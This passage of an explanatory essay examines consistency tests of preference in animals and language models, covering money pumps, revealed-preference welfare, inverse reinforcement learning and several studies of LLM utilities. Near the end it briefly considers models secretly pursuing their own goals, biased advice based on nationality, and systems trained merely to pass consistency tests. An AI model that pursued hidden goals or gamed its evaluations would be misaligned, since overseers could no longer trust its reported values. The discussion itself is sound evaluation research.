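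The same thing can happen outside biology. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Some houses take longer to renovate than others, so a third house on the market can change which of the first two is better to buy.

An unchosen option can also matter as a fallback. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an animal's best choice may depend on whether another option could protect it from a run of bad luck. A bird might risk an unreliable feeding site only when a poor but dependable one is nearby. Because the bird would not visit the dependable site on most days, an experimenter could easily mistake that site for an irrelevant alternative.

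In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis called such results unsurprising because there are really more than three options. A fig when food is scarce is a different option from a fig when food is plentiful. This is right, and if the options are described to include the food supply, one utility function (total food) explains every choice in the table. But the observer has to know that berries are a sign of plentiful food before choosing this description.

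In a laboratory, the forager's rule could become a real mistake. If an experimenter supplies the berries and food stays scarce, the forager still takes the berry over the fig, which now gives it 11.5 units instead of 16. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), also by Houston, McNamara and Steer, discusses bad choices of this kind, where a generally good rule does badly in a particular test. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* separates violations that are a by-product of natural selection from those that selection may have favoured directly. The forager's cycle would belong with the directly favoured violations in the wild and with the by-products in the laboratory.

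A researcher could test such an explanation by training animals in surroundings where the berry predicts nothing. If the cycle comes from what the berry signals, it should fade as the animals learn. The ecologist Tanya Latty told Nature News that one might train animals to forage for items with different probabilities of vanishing and reappearing. *Irrational choice and the value of information* argues that departures from an optimality model can be used to improve it, which is reasonable as long as the improved model also predicts something new.

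### Must a competent agent pass?

If every competent agent had to satisfy the axioms, an observer could skip the test for any agent that was plainly competent. The usual argument that competent agents must satisfy them is the money pump. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple would pay a coin to swap its apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the apple it started with.

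An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid this. Once it has the cherry, it can foresee that buying the banana will lead it to buy the apple. It prefers the cherry to the apple, so it stops there, having paid one coin for a fruit it likes better than the one it had before.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a money pump that works even on an agent that foresees the later offers. The agent can first buy an apple for a coin. If it declines, it can have a banana for free, and if it declines that too, it can choose a free cherry or a free apple. The agent reasons backwards from the last step, where it would choose the cherry. It prefers the banana to the cherry, so it would take the banana at the second step. Its first choice is therefore in effect between an apple for a coin and a free banana. It buys the apple, even though it could have had the same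 apple for free by declining the first two offers.

Completeness is harder to defend this way. Suppose the agent prefers an apple with a coin to an apple alone, but can't rank a banana against either. If it starts with the apple and the coin, it may swap them for a banana, since it has no preference against doing so, and later swap the banana for an apple alone. It has then lost a coin for nothing. But it could equally well have refused either swap.

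Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* proposes that the agent prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the apple with the coin, the agent keeps the banana when offered the plain apple. This policy never makes the agent choose something it likes less than another available option. By contrast, an agent with cyclic preferences could escape Gustafsson's pump only by taking the apple at the last step, when it would rather have the cherry.

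Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational status of an option doesn't depend on parts of the decision that the agent can no longer reach. Once the agent holds the banana, it can no longer get the apple with the coin. If taking the plain apple would be rational for someone who had never had the coin, then by this principle it is rational for this agent too, and a rational agent could lose a coin for no reason. Gustafsson concludes that the incomplete preferences are at fault. Thornley replies that an agent can violate the principle without being any worse off.

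Thornley's reply seems sufficient to answer someone who wants to skip the test and assume completeness because an agent is competent. They would have to show that incompleteness makes an agent do badly, and an agent that follows the policy doesn't. It may still fail a consistency test, because what it takes from a menu depends on what it turned down earlier. If an agent chose a banana over an apple plus a coin in one session, and the plain apple over the banana in another session a month later, its record would contain a strict cycle if the experimenter read both choices as strict preferences.

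The forager is another reason to run the test, because it violates transitivity and still does as well as possible. A trader could money-pump it only by giving it berries that had nothing to do with the food supply. Even a successful money-pump argument shows how an agent ought to choose, and that is poor evidence that a particular animal, person or program chooses that way.

### Keeping the comparisons that always hold

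An observer who can't repair a failed test may still learn something from the choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) propose ranking x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options are and however the experimenter presents them. They judge the agent's welfare by the rankings that meet this condition.

This relation can't contain a cycle if the record covers enough menus. Suppose apple ranked above banana, banana above cherry and cherry above apple. Given all three, the agent couldn't choose any of them, because each ranks below another fruit on the menu. But it has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The proof needs the menu of three, so a record made up only of pairs can still produce a cycle.

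The plum still ranks above the berry, since the forager never takes a berry when there is a plum, and the berry ranks above the fig, since it never takes a fig when there is a berry. But the fig and the plum are unranked, because the forager chooses each over the other on some menu. The relation is therefore not transitive. Bernheim and Rangel accept this because the relation has no cycles, which is enough to ensure that some option on every finite menu has nothing ranked above it.

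The comparison between berry and fig would still mislead a helper, because the forager only ever chose between them when food was plentiful. If the helper brought a berry instead of a fig when food was scarce, the forager would lose 4.5 units. A comparison may fail in a context the agent never faced, even if it holds in every observed one.

Noise is a second problem. If an agent slips on 10 percent of its choices and sees the same pair 20 times, it has only a 12 percent chance of never picking the worse option. With enough repetition, applying the rule strictly would leave nothing ranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to set aside choices as mistakes when there is independent evidence that the agent misunderstood its options, but the choice record alone does not show whether a choice was a slip or a change of mind.

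### Modelling the bias

Another approach is to model the inconsistency as part of how the agent decides. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman model people who may have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. Their method computes how likely the observed choices would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, then updates the probability of each combination accordingly.

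In one scenario, a person walks through a small town with several places to eat and ends up in a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, although another branch of the donut shop was closer to where they started. This route is hard to explain with a method that assumes optimal planning. The person may have wanted the café and given in to temptation, or may have wanted a donut and not known about the nearer branch.

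These explanations make different predictions. Suppose the café is worth 10 to the person and the donut 6, the café is three minutes beyond the shop, and the person divides the value of a reward t minutes away by 1 + t. Five minutes before the shop, the donut is worth 6/6 = 1 and the café 10/9 = 1.11, so the person intends to walk on. At the door, the donut is worth 6 and the café 10/4 = 2.5. The preference reverses 3.5 minutes before the shop. A person offered a binding choice before that point would choose the café, and one offered it after that point would choose the donut. Someone who just wanted a donut would choose it at any distance, and someone who discounted exponentially would never switch.

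An observer can therefore fit the bias model to some choices and test it on others. Predicting those other choices correctly would be a better reason to believe the model than its ability to explain the original inconsistency. Evans and colleagues instead gave human participants the same observations as the model, and the participants also explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about each other, but not that either are correct. Even successful predictions would not remove the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, because a different pairing of values and biases could always predict the same choices.

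### Rewards for imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far an agent's behaviour falls short of optimal, without specifying how it goes wrong. For each demonstrator, the observer declares an upper bound, ε, on the gap between the demonstrator's return and the best possible return. The method keeps every reward function under which this gap is no larger than ε. When several demonstrators share the same true reward, it keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound.

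Suppose demonstrators choose among an apple, a banana and a cherry, and the three rewards are at least zero and add up to 1. The first demonstrators take only apples and bananas, so a reward of ½ for each of these and 0 for the cherry fits their choices perfectly. A new demonstrator takes the cherry 40 percent of the time. Under the same reward, this demonstrator would lose 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, so the observer rules out that reward if they have declared that this demonstrator's loss is less than 0.2. Kim and colleagues use this reasoning to show when a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set of possible rewards. They also prove that a sufficiently varied group of demonstrators can lead to the right set even if none of them is close to optimal. Common methods that fit a single reward to noisy or ranked demonstrations can keep a fixed error in cases where this method's error becomes arbitrarily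 small.

These guarantees depend on declaring ε correctly. If a demonstrator takes the apple 70 percent of the time and the banana 30 percent, and the observer declares a loss of at most ε = 0.03, then the apple can be worth at most 0.1 more than the banana. If the true difference is 0.5, the method excludes the true reward. Declaring a very large ε avoids this mistake but rules out almost no other rewards. The observer needs an independent measure of the demonstrators' skill because the demonstrations can't supply one.

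The method also can't replace the consistency test. A constant reward is compatible with any demonstrators and any ε, so at least one reward always fits, however inconsistent the demonstrators are. Kim and colleagues treat constant rewards as a source of ambiguity and add rules to avoid selecting them, so in making the final choice they again assume that the demonstrators care about something.

### Asking animals what they want

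Researchers who study animal welfare often offer animals housing, food or bedding in pairs and combine the choices into a ranking. Pfefferle and colleagues propose that every such ranking come with an *intransitivity ratio*, the share of triples in which an individual's choices are intransitive. Checking triples is enough because every longer cycle contains an intransitive triple. If an animal prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, then either choice between A and C completes a cycle of three.

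In one experiment, six rhesus macaques and 11 mice each chose between every pair from a set of five liquids. A liquid counted as preferred if the animal chose it more than half the time or, under a stricter rule, at least about 65 percent of the time. If neither liquid met the threshold, the pair counted as a tie.

| Animals and liquids | Ratio, 50% rule | Ratio, 65% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Macaques: two juices, water, salt water, quinine | 0% | 1.67% |
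| Mice: almond milk, apple juice, water, acid, quinine | 0% | 1.82% |
| Mice: two weak sugar solutions, water, weak salt water, acid | 31.82% | 54.55% |

The ratio needs to be compared with chance. An animal that chose at random, without ties, would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples on average. Five liquids make ten triples, so the 11 mice had 110 in total, and 31.82 percent of those is 35 cycles. Random choosers would average 27.5, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The mice's choices among the weak solutions were therefore no more transitive than random ones, and a ranking based on them means very little. Their choices among the stronger liquids were convincingly transitive. All 11 mice avoided every cycle among those five liquids, which a random chooser would do only 12 percent of the time.

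The 65 percent rule changes the benchmark because it treats weaker preferences as ties. Without ties, choices among five options can form cycles in at most five of the ten triples, so a ratio of 54.55 percent must include triples with ties. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, random answers would be intransitive in 14 of 27 patterns, or 52 percent. The stricter threshold therefore raised the ratio without showing that the mice had become less consistent.

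The same mice took both tests, which helps to identify the assumption that failed. They chose consistently when the liquids tasted very different and inconsistently when the tastes were weak. The simplest explanation is that they could hardly tell the weak solutions apart or didn't care which they got. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the second test the mice were seven months older and could drink at any hour instead of only at set times.

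Pfefferle and colleagues also suggest a way to use fewer animals. To place a new option X in a ranking of A, B, C and D, a researcher first compares it with B. If X wins, the researcher compares it with A. If X loses, the researcher compares it with D and, if X wins that, with C. This takes two or three comparisons instead of four. But the method saves time by assuming transitivity rather than testing it, so no result of these comparisons could contradict the ranking.

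Transitivity matters for choices of housing as well as drinks. Browne and colleagues examined individual chickens' choices between environments before using them to measure what the birds want (*Consistency, transitivity and inter-relationships between measures of choice in environmental preference tests with chickens*, 2010). They also compared different measures of choice, a useful precaution given the T-maze results with mice.

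A transitive ranking still doesn't show how much an animal would suffer without the things it ranks highly. To measure that, Pfefferle and colleagues point to experiments that make each option harder to get, for example by requiring more work for it. Animals keep working for food as it gets harder to obtain. Hens' demand for litter to scratch in falls more, which suggests that going without litter harms them less than going without food, though they may still need it.

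## Language models: consistent choices and what they predict

Researchers can learn something from how hard a hen will work for food or litter that they can't learn from its choices between them. They can look for similar evidence in language models. They can also collect many more choices first, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting full or tired. They can fit a utility function to some of the answers, use it to predict others, and then check whether it predicts anything the model does outside the choice task.

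### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to offset any bias toward one letter.

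They then fitted a model of noisy choice. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x, and every time the question comes up, its utility varies around this average with a standard deviation of σ_x. If the variation is normally distributed and independent between outcomes, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If two averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the better outcome wins 92 percent of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it wins only 76 percent. The 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, so the procedure concentrates on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons.

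In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that were not used in the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The low cycle rate rules out random answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model has values. Most people would rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid impact. A model that has learned this ranking can give consistent answers without having those preferences itself. Larger models have learned more about what people consider good, and that alone could make their answers more consistent.

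One model can also produce several consistent rankings on request. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as particular political figures and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had one of 0.13. These utilities describe characters that the model was imitating. When the prompt names no character, the answers may still describe the helpful assistant that the model was trained to be. (Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predicted a model's answers better than one, even without asking it to play different people.)

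Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence that the models represent something related to the ranking. But the formula might be detecting how good people generally consider an outcome, and its success doesn't show that the models use this quantity to choose.

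### Always answering "A"

Language models often choose the same letter whichever option comes first, and averaging over the two orders hides this. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money when the sum was raised to $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and expressed this by answering "A". They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate.

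That improvement doesn't show that the habit expresses indifference, since averaging would also remove a simple bias towards the first letter. The example also doesn't separate indifference from an inability to compare, because the jump to $10,000 is too large. Separating them would take a slight increase, say to $3,100.

### A third portfolio

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

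Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees the constant-ratio rule, and the scores are numbers, so they can't form a cycle. The tests therefore have to compare choices across prompts, where a portfolio's score may change. Every model passed when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took triples in which the first two choices implied an answer to the third, and recorded how often the model gave that answer. Random choices would match it half the time. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table of results lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857.

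The models did much worse on IIA. The researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the other two. Unlike the decoys in the animal experiments, it did not favor either original option. If adding it changed the odds between the original two by a factor of k (where k is at least 1, and k = 1 means no change), the model's score for that comparison was 2/(1 + k).

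| Model | Transitivity | IIA | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Sensitivity of scores to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 | 1.482 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 | 0.381 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 | 0.393 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 1.044 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 | 0.039 |

A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. After such a change, a model that had favoured one portfolio by 1,000 to 1 would still favour it by about 65 to 1, choosing it 98.5 percent of the time instead of 99.9 percent. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the difference becomes visible only when two options are nearly tied.

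The index also makes decisive models look worse. The last column of the table shows how much a model's scores change when utility rises by one unit, which equals one percentage point of return before the adjustment for risk. This change is almost forty times larger for Gemma 4 than for Llama 3.1 (8B). If we treat each model's average IIA score as the score for a typical comparison, adding the third portfolio had the same effect as changing the utility gap by about 1.8 units for Gemma 4 and 4.1 units for Llama. By that measure, Llama is less stable than Gemma 4, although it has the best IIA score of the twelve models.

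A utility function fits the models' choices well within this narrow task. Buchanan and Foster fitted μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in percent) and β measures risk aversion. For the models with public weights, this formula explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the differences between scores. Every model was risk averse, but to different degrees. Under this formula, a model chooses a portfolio with a 10 percent expected return and a standard deviation of 30 over one with 5 percent and 15 if its β is below 0.0067. Qwen 3 (8B), at 0.0031, would choose the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would not. This difference matters to anyone who lets a model invest their money, whether or not the model cares about returns.

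### Dollar amounts that don't fit together

A ranking can be free of cycles even if the amounts someone would pay for each option make no sense. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested these amounts by giving six models a short description of someone's preferences and asking how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

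Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $350, the traveller gains $100 from A and $150 from B, so B's price could rise by $50 before the two offers were equally good. If the model answers $80 when asked directly for that increase, no pair of dollar values fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions of these two kinds, 15 times each, and found the dollar values that best reproduced the average answers. They did this for nine combinations of products and preferences. Five models failed the test of exact consistency in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotel rooms. Although Qwen had the largest error for hotel rooms, it failed the test least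 often, probably because its answers varied so much that violations were hard to detect.

Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Direct comparisons differed significantly from the amounts implied by separate valuations in 42 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. But the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13 percent of cases. As with the portfolios, the order of the preferences was more consistent than their size.

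The models in this experiment were estimating someone else's values, so it did not test their own. It also assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. A traveller on a tight budget might mind an extra $50 more when the ticket is already expensive, and the test would count answers that reflected this as inconsistent. The results therefore show only that no single utility function of this form fits the models' answers, however an item's value depends on its features. People might fail the same test, and Ford and colleagues suggest trying it on them.

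### Making one option better

A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to challenge the claim that coherence grows with scale. They took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, an apartment might lose its kitchen or gain a view. They kept 100 of these sets after checking them with human reviewers and another language model.

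The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model chose each version at least as often as any worse version.

| GPT-5.4 model | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

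The middle-sized model did best in both conditions, and the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Results from three sizes of one model family can't overturn a trend across 23 models, especially since the two tests differ. But a large model that almost never produces a cycle among varied outcomes may still make many mistakes when the outcomes differ more subtly.

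A model that answered at random, but always gave the same answer to the same prompt, would pass about 3 percent of the time. All the models did far better. But a single dip anywhere among seven versions counts as a failure, so a model with a sensible ranking could score badly because of a few small errors.

A model with no preferences could also get a perfect score. If it always answered "A", it would choose every version exactly half the time, so its line would be flat, with no dips. Ajayi and colleagues use other measures that would detect this, including whether the model picks the better version when it directly compares two versions from the same ladder. That comparison also matters for their claim that a dip reveals intransitive preferences, because a model that prefers X to Y, and Y to an improved X, has a cycle only if it also prefers the improved X to the original.

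### Working for a preferred outcome

All the tests so far compare a model's answers with each other. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead tested whether a model does better work when doing so would bring about an outcome it prefers.

Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and type of outcome. They report that the models also passed transitivity checks, but give no figures.

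Some of this accuracy probably came from a simple rule, because each life-saving outcome included a number of people and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. In the rankings for religion, the top three outcomes for every model involved saving 1,000 people and the bottom three involved saving one. The policies had no such numbers, but accuracy on them still averaged 92.1 percent, so the rule can't explain all of the accuracy.

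The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged best. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being shown the outcomes.

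The researchers made three other comparisons to check that the quality of the work could change and that the judges could detect the change. In one, they urged the model to do as well as possible. In another, they told the model it was a "world-class" writer or translator instead of a "skilled" one. In the third, they promised a harmful outcome and compared the work with what the model wrote when no outcome was mentioned.

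| Comparison | Share won by the first version | 95% interval | Model and task pairs with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Exhortation against no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | not given as a total |

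The shares leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. If we count each tie as half a win, the preferred outcome won about 50.6 percent of the time, and the top of the interval would be below 52 percent. Any benefit of promising a preferred outcome was therefore very small.

Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce better work. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that a computer can mark, the models solved 57.7 percent when promised a high-ranked outcome, 59.5 percent when promised a low-ranked one and 57.3 percent when promised nothing. These scores are useful because they don't depend on a language model's opinion of another model's writing.

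### Why the promises may have failed

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices do not reveal the kind of desires that motivate behaviour in animals. To judge this conclusion, we need to know what a model that did care about the outcomes would have done.

An employee works harder for a larger bonus because effort is unpleasant. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of getting an outcome from 40 to 60 percent. The effort is then worth 2 if the outcome is worth 10 more than nothing, and 0.2 if it is worth 1 more than nothing. Someone who needs a gain of at least 0.5 to make the extra effort will do so only for the first outcome. Someone who doesn't mind effort at all will work as hard as they can for both. It is not obvious that a language model has any reason to avoid the effort of writing a better essay.

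The low-ranked outcomes were often good ones, such as saving one person's life. The fitted utilities have no natural zero, so they rank saving one person below saving 1,000 without showing whether the model prefers saving one person to saving no one. A model that cared about saving lives and didn't mind effort would do its best in either case, so comparing high-ranked with low-ranked outcomes would show no difference.

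Two other results count against this explanation. In the exhortation experiment, both versions of the prompt promised money for a children's hospital. A model that wanted the money and did not mind the effort should already have been doing its best, but the exhortation still improved its work. The work was also no better when high-ranked outcomes were at stake than in a competition with nothing at stake. However, an exhortation is partly an instruction about what to write. It lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words and the essays by about 17, and the judges tended to favour longer work. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from following an instruction rather than caring more about winning.

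The models may also not have believed the promise, since it is hardly plausible that a sponsor would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness if an essay won a competition. A model can say it prefers saving 1,000 people without thinking that anyone will be saved, but to write a better essay for their sake, it has to think that the essay could save them. The prompts also told the models to concentrate on the task and not mention the competition, which may have encouraged them to ignore the reward.

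The forced choices were also hypothetical. The schoolchildren who chose between bundles of chips and juice got one of the bundles they had circled, but no one received a kayak or was saved from an illness because of a model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences. A fairer test of motivation would promise something small that the experimenters could deliver, such as a donation, and check whether the model expected them to deliver it.

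A hypothetical promise can affect a model's work. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. If the models would also rank these harmful outcomes last, then a dispreferred outcome changed their behaviour. But the researchers chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so a trained reaction to harmful requests could explain the effect equally well. Ranking the harmful outcomes with the others would at least show whether the quality of the work fell gradually with utility or only when the prompt mentioned something forbidden.

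In this experiment, knowing a model's forced choices would have barely helped someone predict the quality of its work. This does not establish that the models have no goals, and the experiment left out the most capable models because they were too expensive to test. On the "as if" reading, the utilities still accurately describe the choices but not much else.

### Predicting advice and refusals

Preferences are better at predicting other kinds of behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the same experiments found mixed results or no effect on task performance.

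The two papers are therefore consistent with each other. Recommending one charity over another is a choice much like the one in the original test, and deciding whether to refuse a request is also a choice. What the model has learned about which outcomes are better can guide all of these answers. Writing a good essay requires no judgement about the sponsor's cause, so that knowledge would not obviously affect the essay unless the model wants the cause to succeed.

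Mazeika and colleagues report a similar success with open-ended questions. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, without listing the options. Across such questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The models did more here than choose between "A" and "B", but they were still reporting preferences when asked.

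A model's answers about its preferences can conflict. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny valuing people of one country above another if asked directly, and they treat the forced choices as revealing its hidden values. But the denial is also behaviour, so an observer needs a reason beyond the fitted utilities to decide which answer better predicts what the model would do with real lives at stake.

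Zhou and Ackerman suggest that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern, since they don't motivate the models. This eases the worry that a model might secretly work towards its own ends, but its advice can still do harm. For example, a model that is biased against some nationality can do harm by recommending charities according to that bias, even if it has no goals of its own. The findings of Slama and colleagues suggest that forced choices could help to detect such a bias.

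### Training a system to pass

Developers can also change the preferences they measure. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) further to show one of two levels of risk aversion (a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045), and they report that its choices closely matched the targets. They had picked the utility function themselves, so they knew it before testing the model. A successful test therefore shows that the training worked on portfolios of this kind, but not that the model would be equally cautious when advising a family on how much to save.

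Mazeika and colleagues trained the same Llama model on about 10,000 forced choices so that its answers would match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced its political bias and that the change carried over to new scenarios. They say the method changes the model's utilities directly, while other methods only adjust its outputs. But this method also adjusts outputs, since it rewards the model for answering "A" or "B" with the right probability. Forced choices predicted little about the effort that Zhou and Ackerman measured, so changing those choices may leave much of a model's other behaviour unchanged.

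Both of these methods train a model towards particular preferences. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* raises the possibility of training a model to satisfy the axioms instead, which would not specify what it should prefer. A developer might penalize the model whenever its choices under budgets violated GARP. The money-pump index could serve as the penalty, although its sudden jumps could make it awkward to train on.

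The system could avoid such a penalty in many ways. For example, it could divide every budget evenly between two goods, as the worm with no sense of smell did, and get a perfect efficiency index. It might learn this rule only because it is an easy way to avoid the penalty. A system can also satisfy the axioms while consistently preferring harmful outcomes.

Training a system on the test also makes a pass weaker evidence of stable preferences. Suppose a system with stable preferences would pass 98 percent of the time and one without them would pass 10 percent. A pass is then almost ten times as likely with stable preferences as without them. If training raises the second figure to 95 percent, a pass is about equally likely either way, so an observer who sees one should hardly change their mind. Making the test more powerful against random choice wouldn't help, because the trained system no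 longer chooses at random.

Passing a consistency test may still be useful, because a system that reliably avoids cycles is harder for a trader to exploit and easier for its users to predict, whatever produces its choices. Ajayi and colleagues want to use their ladders as a training signal because they consider coherent values necessary for trust. For this purpose, the system has to be consistent in the situations where people will rely on it. A system trained on artificial budgets might learn to be consistent only on such budgets.

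Learning more than that would require tests that the training didn't target. A developer who trained a system on forced choices could check whether its dollar valuations were now consistent with each other, whether it responded sensibly when one option got slightly better, and whether its advice followed the same ranking as its choices. The developer could also repeat the experiment with the promised outcomes. If the system began to do better work for outcomes it ranked highly, and the training had never rewarded this, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than passing the consistency test again. The developer might not welcome this result, because training intended to make the system consistent would also have given it something to pursue.
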